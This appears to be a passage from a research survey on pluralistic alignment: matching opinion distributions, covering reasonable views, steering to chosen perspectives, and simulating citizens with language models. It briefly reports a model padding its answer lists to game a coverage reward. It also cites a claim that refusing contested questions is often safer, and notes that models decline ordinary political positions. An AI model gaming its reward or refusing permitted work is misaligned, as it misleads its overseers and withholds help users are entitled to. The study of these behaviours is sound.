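A model that matches the distribution of opinion in a population also expresses that population's worst opinions. Suppose 55% of people give one answer to a question, 37% another, and 8% an answer that the developer considers dangerous. Over a million replies to that question, the model would give the dangerous answer about 80,000 times.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. Removing the 8% that falls outside the window and rescaling the rest gives roughly 60:40. The result no longer matches the population, and the developer has decided which opinions count. I don't think this objection is fatal, because a developer with any other target has to make the same decision. But developers can't adequately defend a model's answers by saying "we only reflect what people think".

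In the style task from Kim and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the evaluators wanted unfriendly replies, so a perfectly proportional model would be unfriendly to one user in five. Few developers would count that as success. Before asking for proportional representation, they need to decide which differences between people should be represented that way.

Halpern and colleagues offer a more automatic filter. They measure how often each reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and call it an outlier if this rate exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin for calibration error. They prove that outliers can hold only a limited share of the weight (at most a quarter if the multiple is five), so removing them worsens calibration only to a limited extent.

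The guarantee is useful only where people mostly agree. In the dataset with an average majority of 63%, even the best function disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time. Three times that is more than 100%, so nothing could count as an outlier at that multiple. The filter also detects rarity rather than harm, so it would keep a dangerous opinion that many people share and could remove a harmless one that few do. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the annotators.

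### Choosing the population

Someone also has to choose whose distribution the model should match. If Americans split 55:45 on a question and the world splits 30:70, one set of probabilities can't match both. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general model such as ChatGPT, and note that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

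Choosing a broad population makes the target easier to estimate but can hide serious errors, as with the model that swapped the views of younger and older citizens. In Wu and Bodhwani's original example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option, and the model swaps the two figures. The total variation distance is zero overall but 0.6 within each group. A model that ignored the groups and predicted 50% for everyone would also have an overall distance of zero, but its distance within each group would be only 0.3.

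Training on the overall shares can't correct this, because any two group predictions that average 50% fit those shares equally well. The developer has to collect answers by group and include the group in the target, which is why the definition includes $g$. That brings back the problem of small samples, and the model also needs a way to identify which group a question is about. A pollster can name the group in the prompt. If a user doesn't name one, the developer must either choose a default population or have the model infer the user's group, and a wrong inference could produce the reversal in the example.

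## The case for showing every reasonable view or following a chosen one

Under both the majority-position target and the distributional target, someone who asks once about the voting age hears only one side and doesn't learn why the other side disagrees. Overton pluralism puts all the reasonable answers into one reply, and steerable pluralism lets the user choose whose answer to hear.

### The window of reasonable answers

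Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer may add restrictions, for example on safety. The Overton window of a question $x$ is the set of its reasonable answers,

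$$W(x) = \{y : (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains every pairing of a question with a reasonable answer. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for each question equals $W(x)$.

To meet this definition, a reply has to include everything in the window and leave out everything else. If $Y$ is the set of answers in the reply, the two measures are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|Y \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|Y \cap W|}{|Y|}.$$

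Suppose the window for the voting age contains "lower it to 16" and "keep it at 18". A reply that only defends keeping it at 18 has 50% coverage and 100% validity. A reply that gives both answers and adds "take the vote away from everyone under 40" has 100% coverage and 67% validity. Wu and Bodhwani want evidence of validity as well as coverage, because a model's varied list of views can include some with no support in the relevant population.

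The main argument for Overton pluralism is that it helps people deliberate. Sorensen and colleagues observe that language models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice affects users' decisions. A reply that presents several views lets the user weigh them before settling on one. It also supplies some of the deliberation missing from the simulated citizen assembly, whose members never heard one another's reasons. Whether such replies improve people's judgement is an empirical question. The leading benchmark for Overton pluralism measures whether people feel that a reply represents their view, so it doesn't answer that question.

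### Do people find their own view in the reply?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases that benchmark, OvertonBench, on a survey of 1,208 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view, rated how well each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

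The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of the reply is at least 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many participants hold it.

A question on gun control produced six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

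| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, in the weighted column) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any of the eight models covered it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models' unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. Even the best replies from all eight models combined missed almost a third of the viewpoints. The weighted scores are more surprising. A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, so the models often failed to satisfy the largest group.

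Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group disagree among themselves about whether a reply represents them. Chance may also play a role, because average ratings vary more in small groups. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint with 5% support is held by three people. Suppose the members of every group would rate some reply 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A group of three would reach an average of 4 by chance about a third of the time, while a group of 37 would do so about 2% of the time. Some of the apparent coverage of small viewpoints may therefore be noise.

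Fifteen of the questions came from Model Slant, an earlier dataset in which people compared pairs of replies and judged their political lean. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used this overlap to compare coverage with perceived neutrality for the seven models tested in both studies. The correlation was −0.41, so models with better coverage tended to look more slanted. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues explain that a bland centrist reply can look neutral while leaving out minority views, and that a reply raising several views can look biased by comparison.

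The explanation is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. With so few, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. The data are consistent with the weaker claim that coverage and neutrality are different properties, which a developer would have to test separately.

Coverage also depends heavily on which questions are asked. On the 15 political ones, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score. On the other 45, which cover subjects such as work, religion and family, DeepSeek V3 had the highest weighted score and o4-mini the lowest.

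Because human studies are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, they replaced the human ratings with predictions for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes close agreement easy to reach. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, largely because the predictions move Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the predictions to narrow the candidates before a human study. A shortlist of the four models with the highest predicted scores would keep o4-mini, which came first in the human ratings, but would include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Llama 3.3-70B, which came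 third.

### Training one model to cover several views

Ordinary post-training may already push models in this direction, since *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports a shift towards longer answers that combine several views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, was designed to produce such answers. Several smaller models, each trained on texts from a different community, comment on the question, and another model merges their comments into one reply.

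Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to give several perspectives even when the user doesn't ask for them. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives.

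Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from 16,000 examples to list perspectives, naming who holds each one, and then to summarise them in prose. In the second, the model wrote a group of replies to each situation, a program scored them, and training made replies that scored above the group's average more likely.

Fu and colleagues trained a small model to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, so that the program can detect a reference perspective in a reply even when the wording differs. The program pairs a sentence with a reference perspective only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity passes a threshold. It then removes both before matching the next pair, so one sentence can't count for several perspectives. A reply gets up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

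Without the small reward for avoiding repetition, replies kept growing during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model padding its list to raise coverage. Giving that reward the same weight as coverage reduced the coverage result from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

They tested the models in two main ways. The first used a classifier to estimate, from 0 to 100, how strongly a reply implied each reference perspective. The second used an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. "Prompted" means that the instructions asked for several perspectives.

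| Model | Implied perspectives | OvertonBench, machine-judged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat Modular Pluralism by 19% on the first test, the comparison Fu and colleagues feature in their abstract, but scored 8% lower on the second, OvertonBench. OvertonBench is the better guide to new questions because the first test draws on the same collection as the training data. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat Modular Pluralism on both tests, by 20% and 10%. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored highest on OvertonBench. Machine judges reproduced the human ranking poorly, so the smaller gaps in the OvertonBench column don't mean much.

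The scoring program also rewards a reply for covering the reference perspectives without checking whether the perspectives it lists are valid. A reply that lists all five reference perspectives and three invented ones loses no points as long as the invented ones are distinct. A language model generated the references, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they may lean towards the values of majority groups. Human reviewers removed the worst mistakes, but training on the references still teaches a model to cover another model's account of what people believe.

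### A close split and a lopsided one

Suppose citizens split 55:45 on the voting age and 95:5 on another question, and a model writes one paragraph for each view. That is about right for the voting age, but on the other question it gives half of the reply to a view that 5% of citizens hold, and the reader may conclude that the public is evenly divided. Critics of news reports make the same charge of false balance when a fringe claim gets as much airtime as an established one.

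OvertonBench can't detect the problem, because a reply that covers both views scores 1 on both questions, with or without weighting, however it divides its space. The weights only affect replies that leave out a view. A reply with only the majority's view gets a weighted score of 0.55 on the first question and 0.95 on the second.

The definition of the window offers a partial defence, because an answer counts as correct if the overwhelming majority agree on it. At 95:5, the model might therefore give only that answer. But Sorensen and colleagues don't put a number on "overwhelming", and any cutoff makes the reply change abruptly. With a minimum of 10% support, a view that 11% of people hold gets a full paragraph and one that 9% hold gets nothing. Evidence can also rightly keep an unpopular answer in the window, since 5% of the public may be right about a factual question.

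It is better for the model to state how much support each view has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this, but say that 2024 models struggled to do it. A statement such as "About 95% of citizens take the first view and 5% the second" removes most of the false impression that the views have similar support, while keeping the minority's reasons in the answer.

The percentages describe a reference population, though, so a developer who wants them must choose that population and collect its answers, just as for a distributional target. Sorensen and colleagues also mention certainty as an alternative to support, and the two can differ. If the public splits 55:45 on a factual question that specialists regard as settled, a reply that reports only the poll misleads readers by suggesting that the answer is uncertain.

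In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a rule that deliberately ignores the size of each side. An answer should be one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Suppose 80% of the "no" side and 40% of the "yes" side approve of one reply, while 60% of each side approve of another. Stray's rule picks the second reply. If the sides split 55:45, this lowers overall approval only from 62% to 60%, but at 95:5 it lowers it from 78% to 60%. Equal treatment therefore reduces overall approval only slightly on the voting age, but much more on a question where hardly anyone is on the "yes" side.

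### Following a chosen perspective

Some users want the case for one side rather than a survey of opinion, such as a student who has to argue for votes at 16 in a debate. Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism relative to a set $A$ of attributes, which can be cultures, schools of thought or particular values. Given a question $x$ and any attribute $a$ in $A$, the model must produce a reply that is consistent with $a$ or follows from it.

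In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a city is considering more car-free streets, and the user asks the model to prioritise access for people with limited mobility. To pass the test, the reply must explain that priority and follow it through, rather than just be different.

The case for steering rests on user choice. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model aligned so firmly with one outlook that nobody can steer it away is of little use to people with other outlooks. They cite evidence that many models skew towards the views of Americans who are white, male, liberal and wealthy. Steering also spares the developer from deciding which answer to the voting-age question the model should favour, because each user decides what to ask for.

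The effect of steering depends heavily on whether the user names a moral framework or a population. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a framework may settle a dilemma completely, whereas the members of a population will still disagree. Among the under-40s in the earlier example, 70% supported the lower voting age and 30% opposed it. A model that answers "yes" every time a user asks for the view of someone under 40 presents the majority's view as the whole group's. It is applying the majority-position target within the group, which is how steering produces stereotypes.

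Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can react strongly to a group label while exaggerating the differences between groups. They consider demographic labels most useful for defining a reference population and checking a model against it, not for guessing what a member believes. A user can avoid the problem by naming a view, such as the belief that anyone who pays tax should be able to vote, instead of a group. If the user wants to know about the group itself, the model needs one of the other pluralistic targets for that group.

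An organisation's past decisions can be used to test whether models follow a perspective faithfully, because they record the policy that a model should apply. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, analysed 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They estimated how much weight the court gave to each of 45 features of a case, such as delays, and did the same for ten models' verdicts. They then compared the models' weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

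Without guidance, the models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When Weller and Barkett told them which features the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.6 and GPT-5.4-nano from −0.21 to about 0.7. Models that started close to the court's weights gained little. The estimates are rough because the 45 features predict the court's own decisions only moderately well, but such large gains suggest a clearly stated policy can steer a model substantially.

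The second test used historical German credit decisions. With the same guidance, all five models scored 0.21 or below, partly because they still gave protected attributes, such as sex and foreign-worker status, less weight than the lender had. Weller and Barkett note that a model that matched the lender closely might be reproducing discrimination. Higher fidelity is therefore not always better, and someone has to decide which perspectives a model may follow.

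Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers should rule out some attributes, such as hate speech, and that the choice will be as subjective as drawing the Overton window. In practice, models exclude much more. *POW* (2025) examined which political positions models would argue for and found that most were unwilling or unable to defend authoritarian positions of the left or the right, which may be deliberate. But most also failed to argue for combining free-market economics with social liberalism, an ordinary political position in many countries. Coverage grew across successive versions of Meta's Llama, to as much as half of the political space. A steerable model with gaps like these can follow only some users' chosen views.

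### When the user names no perspective

The formal definition of steerable pluralism covers only requests that specify an attribute. Many people will specify none and ask only whether 16-year-olds should vote. The model could then give the majority's answer, draw one at random or set out the range of reasonable views. Whichever default the developer chooses, it needs a second target, so steerable pluralism can't replace the other targets.

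If the developer doesn't choose a default, training will produce one. *POW* reports that most of the tested models took left-leaning, liberal positions when the researchers assigned them no role. A perfectly steerable model could still give those positions to everyone who doesn't know they can ask for others or doesn't think to ask.

Asking users which perspective they want would avoid this, but it slows down every conversation. Inferring the perspective from context is smoother but riskier. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' replies with the claims people make in open discussions, and finds that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief. Someone who mentions in passing that they oppose letting 16-year-olds vote may then hear less from the other side, although they never asked for a one-sided answer. If they had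 asked for one, the same behaviour would count as faithful steering, so a tester needs to know what the user requested as well as what the model wrote.

### What the laboratories ask for

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the company's public guidance on model behaviour around five values. Two of these, faithfulness to human intent and human agency, bear directly on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and developers set.

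*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model may raise considerations a user might have missed, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's actual decision. The passage concerns the people whose instructions the model follows, but its reasoning would also count against treating the votes of six simulated citizens as a decision by the public.

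An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had more specific guidance about opinions. OpenAI asked its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to be objective by default, but still be willing to explore other perspectives. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* covers two defaults from that version, which were to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. Mowshowitz considers the October revision similar to the old Spec in philosophy and practice, so the approach has probably survived.

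This comes closest to steerable pluralism within limits, with something like Overton pluralism as the default. It has little in common with a majority-position or distributional target, since users get neither the majority's answer nor one drawn at random. Being "objective" is still a weaker requirement than covering the Overton window, because a centrist summary could seem objective while leaving out several groups' views. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases. One hard case would be a question that splits the public 95:5, with some evidence on the minority's side.

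Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. A tester can check whether a model follows a rule about presenting any point on a spectrum by asking for each position on a list and counting refusals. Fairness as a character trait is harder to check this way, and a tester would have to look at how people on each side receive the answers, as OvertonBench does with its ratings.

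## Whether simulated citizens disagree as people do

A developer who preserves a 55:45 split assumes that real people split roughly that way. When the votes come from simulated citizens, as in the assembly that Mazeika and colleagues built from census profiles, the split is a model's output and may be wrong. In comparisons on surveys from many countries, simulated respondents usually differ from one another less than real ones do, a pattern researchers call variance collapse.

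### Too little variety

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measures the collapse on SocSci210, a collection of social-science experiments. For each outcome, it compares the standard deviation of people's answers with that of predictions by a language model called Socrates-DPO. The model's standard deviation was typically about half of people's (a median ratio of 0.49) and was smaller on 92.4% of outcomes. On 28 outcomes, the model predicted the same answer for everyone.

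That extreme case also occurs in opinion surveys. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) prompted the small language model Phi-3 to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. Each question was answered 500 times at a temperature of 0.9, so an answer with even a 1% probability would almost certainly have appeared. The model still gave the same answer every time on some questions, from 6 for Latin Americans to 17 for liberals.

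With no persona at all, Phi-3 gave a single answer on 10 questions. The average across the ten personas was 9.8, so by this measure adding personas barely changed how often the model collapsed to one answer. OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group, gave a single answer on at most 7. It matched the real distributions better than the personas did for most groups, but it often overstated how much a group's members disagree.

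Variance collapse also depends on the question. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (July 2026), Ku, Liu and colleagues used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight models a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the population's overall answers, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on about 960 respondents at a time. The table shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, so a value below 1 means the predictions vary too little.

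| Question | gpt-oss | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you like the Democratic Progressive Party? | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Did the government handle COVID-19 well? | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Do you trust political parties? | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Would a strong leader who can ignore parliament be good? | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

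The first two questions are partisan, so respondents' party largely predicts their answers. The last two depend more on personal judgement, which the other answers predict poorly. Since the random forest shows the same pattern, Ku and colleagues conclude that variance collapse comes partly from predicting individuals with limited information, and not from language models alone.

They also suggest that language models may preserve diversity better than the random forest does, but random guessing can also produce a wide spread. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, gpt-oss had a ratio of 1.24, meaning its answers varied more than real people's. The three models averaged only 23% accuracy on that question, compared with 56% for the random forest, whose ratio was 0.69.

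### Best guesses and stated distributions

Suppose that 52% of citizens under 40 and 58% of older citizens oppose lowering the voting age. If the two groups are the same size, 55% of all citizens oppose it. A profile that contains only an age doesn't determine which side a simulated citizen should take. If each one gives the most likely answer for its age, which amounts to greedy decoding once per citizen, they all say "no" and the panel splits 100:0.

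The variance of an answer $Y$ among people with different profiles $X$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

Variance in people's answers comes partly from differences between the average answers of people with different profiles and partly from differences among people who share a profile. A simulated panel whose members each give the average answer for their profile loses the variance within profiles. If profiles explain a fifth of the variance, the standard deviation of the panel's answers falls to $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of its true value.

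Simulated citizens lose most of the variation found within groups of real people. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 Korean personas the questions from national surveys. On three environmental questions, respondents named their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time. Two personas played by GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, did so 46% to 47% of the time.

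Sampling the answers should restore the lost variation if the model's probabilities for each citizen are right. But Jang and colleagues had the personas choose between two positions and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 didn't reduce the average gap between the personas' shares and the survey's, which stayed at 31 percentage points. The model's probabilities were evidently too concentrated before decoding.

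Another remedy is to ask each simulated citizen for percentages instead of a vote, then average the answers. In the example, the younger citizens would state 52% and the older ones 58%, and the average would be 55%. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on US opinion questions, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B. The averaged percentages were consistently closer to the real answers than the vote counts were, because the votes often concentrated on one option and left others with none.

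The comparison put voting at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues wrote these personas from a single attribute, such as "female", which gave them little basis for differing, and ran the simulations at a temperature of zero. Voting might do better with fuller profiles and sampling. Still, the finding fits earlier research. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes that research as showing that models describe a group's distribution better than they simulate its members.

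Lee and colleagues also tried panels of 30, 50 and 100 personas and found that the gains levelled off near 30. With real people, going from 30 to 100 would cut the standard error on a question that splits people 55:45 from 9 points to 5. Adding simulated citizens helps less because, as in the jury-theorem example, they share one model's errors. Since 30 was the smallest panel tested, a smaller one might work as well.

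Asking each of the six citizens in the assembly for a percentage would also have avoided the limit of seven possible shares, because six percentages can average to almost any value.

### Collapse onto the leading answer

Divided opinion is common in real surveys. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, analysed GlobalOpinionQA, which contains answers from 131 countries to 2,088 survey questions. In 56.8% of the 28,763 question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support.

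Wu and colleagues found that, on these pairs, two existing methods gave too much probability to one option and too little to the others that people chose, a failure they call majority-default collapse. One method simply tells the model which country to answer for. The other, Modular Pluralism, uses separate models for different communities. On one question, the most popular answer had only 30% support, yet both methods concentrated probability on a single option.

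Their own method is meant to restore variation within groups. For each question, a language model selects relevant attributes, such as religion or education, and the software combines them into groups using public statistics. The model then writes several perspectives for each group and gives a distribution of answers for each perspective. The software averages these distributions. The method uses no survey answers for training.

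Across four language models and two sets of questions, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism. The average distance on the full collection was still 0.27 to 0.29. For a question with two answers that splits people 55:45, a distance of 0.27 would mean that the model gave the larger side 84% to 89%, so the method only partly corrects the collapse.

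The most informative test kept the groups fixed and varied only the number of perspectives. On data where Wu and colleagues could reconstruct the groups' real answers, the average distance within groups was 0.38 with one perspective per group and 0.27 with several. The distance for whole countries fell from 0.31 to 0.21. However, counting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population. Wu and colleagues found that the method tended to make larger errors on larger groups, which may explain this.

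### What to put in a profile

Li, Chen and colleagues (March 2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested whether richer profiles make simulated citizens less alike, using about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas contained only census data, such as age, sex, race and state. A language model then added facts such as income and education, followed by subjective attributes such as political views. The most detailed personas were free-form descriptions written by the model.

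Language models then simulated the personas' votes in the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Personas with only census data came closest to the real results, and the vote drifted left as personas included more model-written detail. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the most detailed personas and cast their votes, every state went Democratic in 2024. Li and colleagues noticed that the descriptions were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", with little about hardship. Another model, Yi-34B, however, leaned clearly to the right when it simulated voters.

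The assembly's profiles contained no model-written detail, so they avoided this source of drift, but they still left out most of what makes two people with the same job and income disagree. Lee and colleagues found that adding detail helps when it comes from the survey's own respondents. Personas inferred from film reviews, shopping histories or other surveys rarely beat a prompt that named one demographic attribute. Personas built from respondents' real demographics and their answers to 80% of a survey did beat it on the remaining questions, with an average total variation distance of 0.134 against 0.149. The gain is modest, and the method requires running most of the survey first.

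Jang and colleagues removed information from their personas step by step. With a full life story, GPT-6-sol's answers to eight policy questions differed from the survey's by 31 points on average. The gap was 30 points when the persona gave only a Korean citizen's sex, age, education and region. It rose to 39 points when the model was told only that it was a Korean citizen, and to 41 with no persona.

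The other five models had gaps of 23 to 31 points. Newer models were not reliably better, as the much older GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 30. Predicting 50:50 on every question would have been off by only 9 points, because the Koreans surveyed were fairly evenly divided. GPT-6-sol's personas were also no better than chance at predicting which demographic groups favoured a position more. They got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties.

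The real respondents had ranked options from longer lists, while the personas chose between two, which could have made the comparison unfair. But when Jang and colleagues gave the personas the original questionnaire, the gap on the seven comparable questions was 31 points, slightly larger than with the two-way choice.

Some uses require less accuracy. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by their average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey also let the model rank questions by how much people's answers varied, though it still underestimated the variation. A developer could use such a model to choose which questions to put to real people, but its vote shares would be a poor training target.

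### When simulated citizens talk to each other

The simulated assembly had no discussion, and adding some would make it look more like a real one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested whether simulated discussions end as human ones do. The study used records of 100 groups working on the Wason task, a puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. Each participant had a simulated counterpart that started from the answer the person gave before the discussion.

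Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51% ended with everyone giving the same answer. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Across all 100 human groups, only 24% agreed, but that figure exaggerates the difference between people and simulations because about a fifth of the people never posted a message and were scored on their last recorded answer.

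Agreement also did not mean that a group was right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups reached consensus, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

It's unclear how far this extends to questions like the voting age, which have no correct answer. Shao also used simulated participants to replay a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which had involved 20 people in five groups. The simulated participants changed their opinions less than the real ones did. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulated groups always agree too much.

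Jang and colleagues studied policy questions with groups of six simulated citizens, who started split three against three and spoke for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the citizens changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The researchers then repeated the sessions but showed each citizen only its own earlier statements. For five of six models, the average outcome was nearly the same, so much of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on the other citizens.

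Jang and colleagues also replayed a real deliberation from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

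| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Simulated panels, range across six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its three-day session, and it recommended resuming construction. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. The models gave the real outcome correctly when Jang and colleagues asked them directly, but still didn't reproduce it in the simulations. The simulations left out the real session's expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, which may have mattered. Even so, a developer who used the majority vote of any of these simulated panels as a label would have trained a model on the opposite of the real panel's decision.

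### What an error costs each target

Suppose that 48% of citizens would say "no" to lowering the voting age, but simulated citizens put the figure at 53%.

| Target | Correct probability of "no" | Probability from the simulated votes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | 48% | 53% | 5 points |
| Majority-position | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The distributional target is off by 5 points, the same error as in the simulation. The majority-position target is reversed, since the true majority says "yes". If the simulation had put a true 80% at 85%, the distributional target would still be off by 5 points, but the majority-position target would be correct.

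The reversal becomes more likely as the simulated panel grows. A panel of six voters, with ties broken by a coin toss, produces the wrong label 56% of the time, compared with 97% for a panel of 1,001.

How much the reversal matters depends on why the developer wanted the majority's answer. A model that always outputs "no" matches the answers of 48% of citizens instead of the 52% that the correct label would match, so average agreement falls by only 4 points. But if the developer wanted the larger side to win, the model has failed entirely.

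The Korean results show both kinds of error. In one question, 61% of real respondents and all but a handful of GPT-6-sol's personas chose flexible work over higher parental-leave benefits. The personas give the right majority label, but a distributional target based on them would be off by 39 points. In another, 54% of people and 43% of personas said stronger penalties should come before voluntary efforts to protect the environment. This 11-point error is much smaller, but it reverses the majority label.

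Reversals were common on close questions. On the five questions with real majorities of 51% to 58%, the six models' personas chose the wrong side in 20 of 30 cases, compared with the 15 expected by chance. On the three questions with majorities of 61% to 70%, they chose the right side in all 18 cases. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so these are far fewer than 48 independent tests, but the pattern is what the arithmetic predicts. Simulated majorities are least reliable on divided questions, which are the ones on which a developer would most want to consult the public.

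For Overton pluralism, the exact shares matter less than whether each view appears at all. On the environmental questions with eight or nine options, GPT-6-sol's personas used only about half as many pairs of answers as real people did. A window of reasonable answers based on the personas' choices would leave out views that real people hold. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments, because their simulated citizens gave varied reasons for both sides. The researchers had no data on people's own arguments, so they couldn't check whether those reasons cover what people would say.

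Steering by group works poorly when the personas in a group are too alike or when the model reverses the differences between groups. A user who asks for the view of older Koreans may get a uniform answer that most older Koreans reject.

Correct shares on every question still wouldn't show whether the same people lose each time, because that depends on how answers to different questions are related. Williams and colleagues measured how answers to each pair of questions varied together across their ten groups and compared the pattern with the real survey's. The correlation was 0.16 for persona prompting and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real survey. OpinionGPT was more accurate on single questions, so a developer who checked only the shares would have picked it even though it was worse at reproducing the relationships between opinions.

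## Whether trained models keep the spread of opinion

A developer with accurate vote shares still has to teach the model to reproduce them and preserve them through later training. In theory, reward maximization makes a 55:45 split more lopsided. Measurements of released models mostly show this effect, although researchers dispute how much of value is lost.

### Before and after alignment

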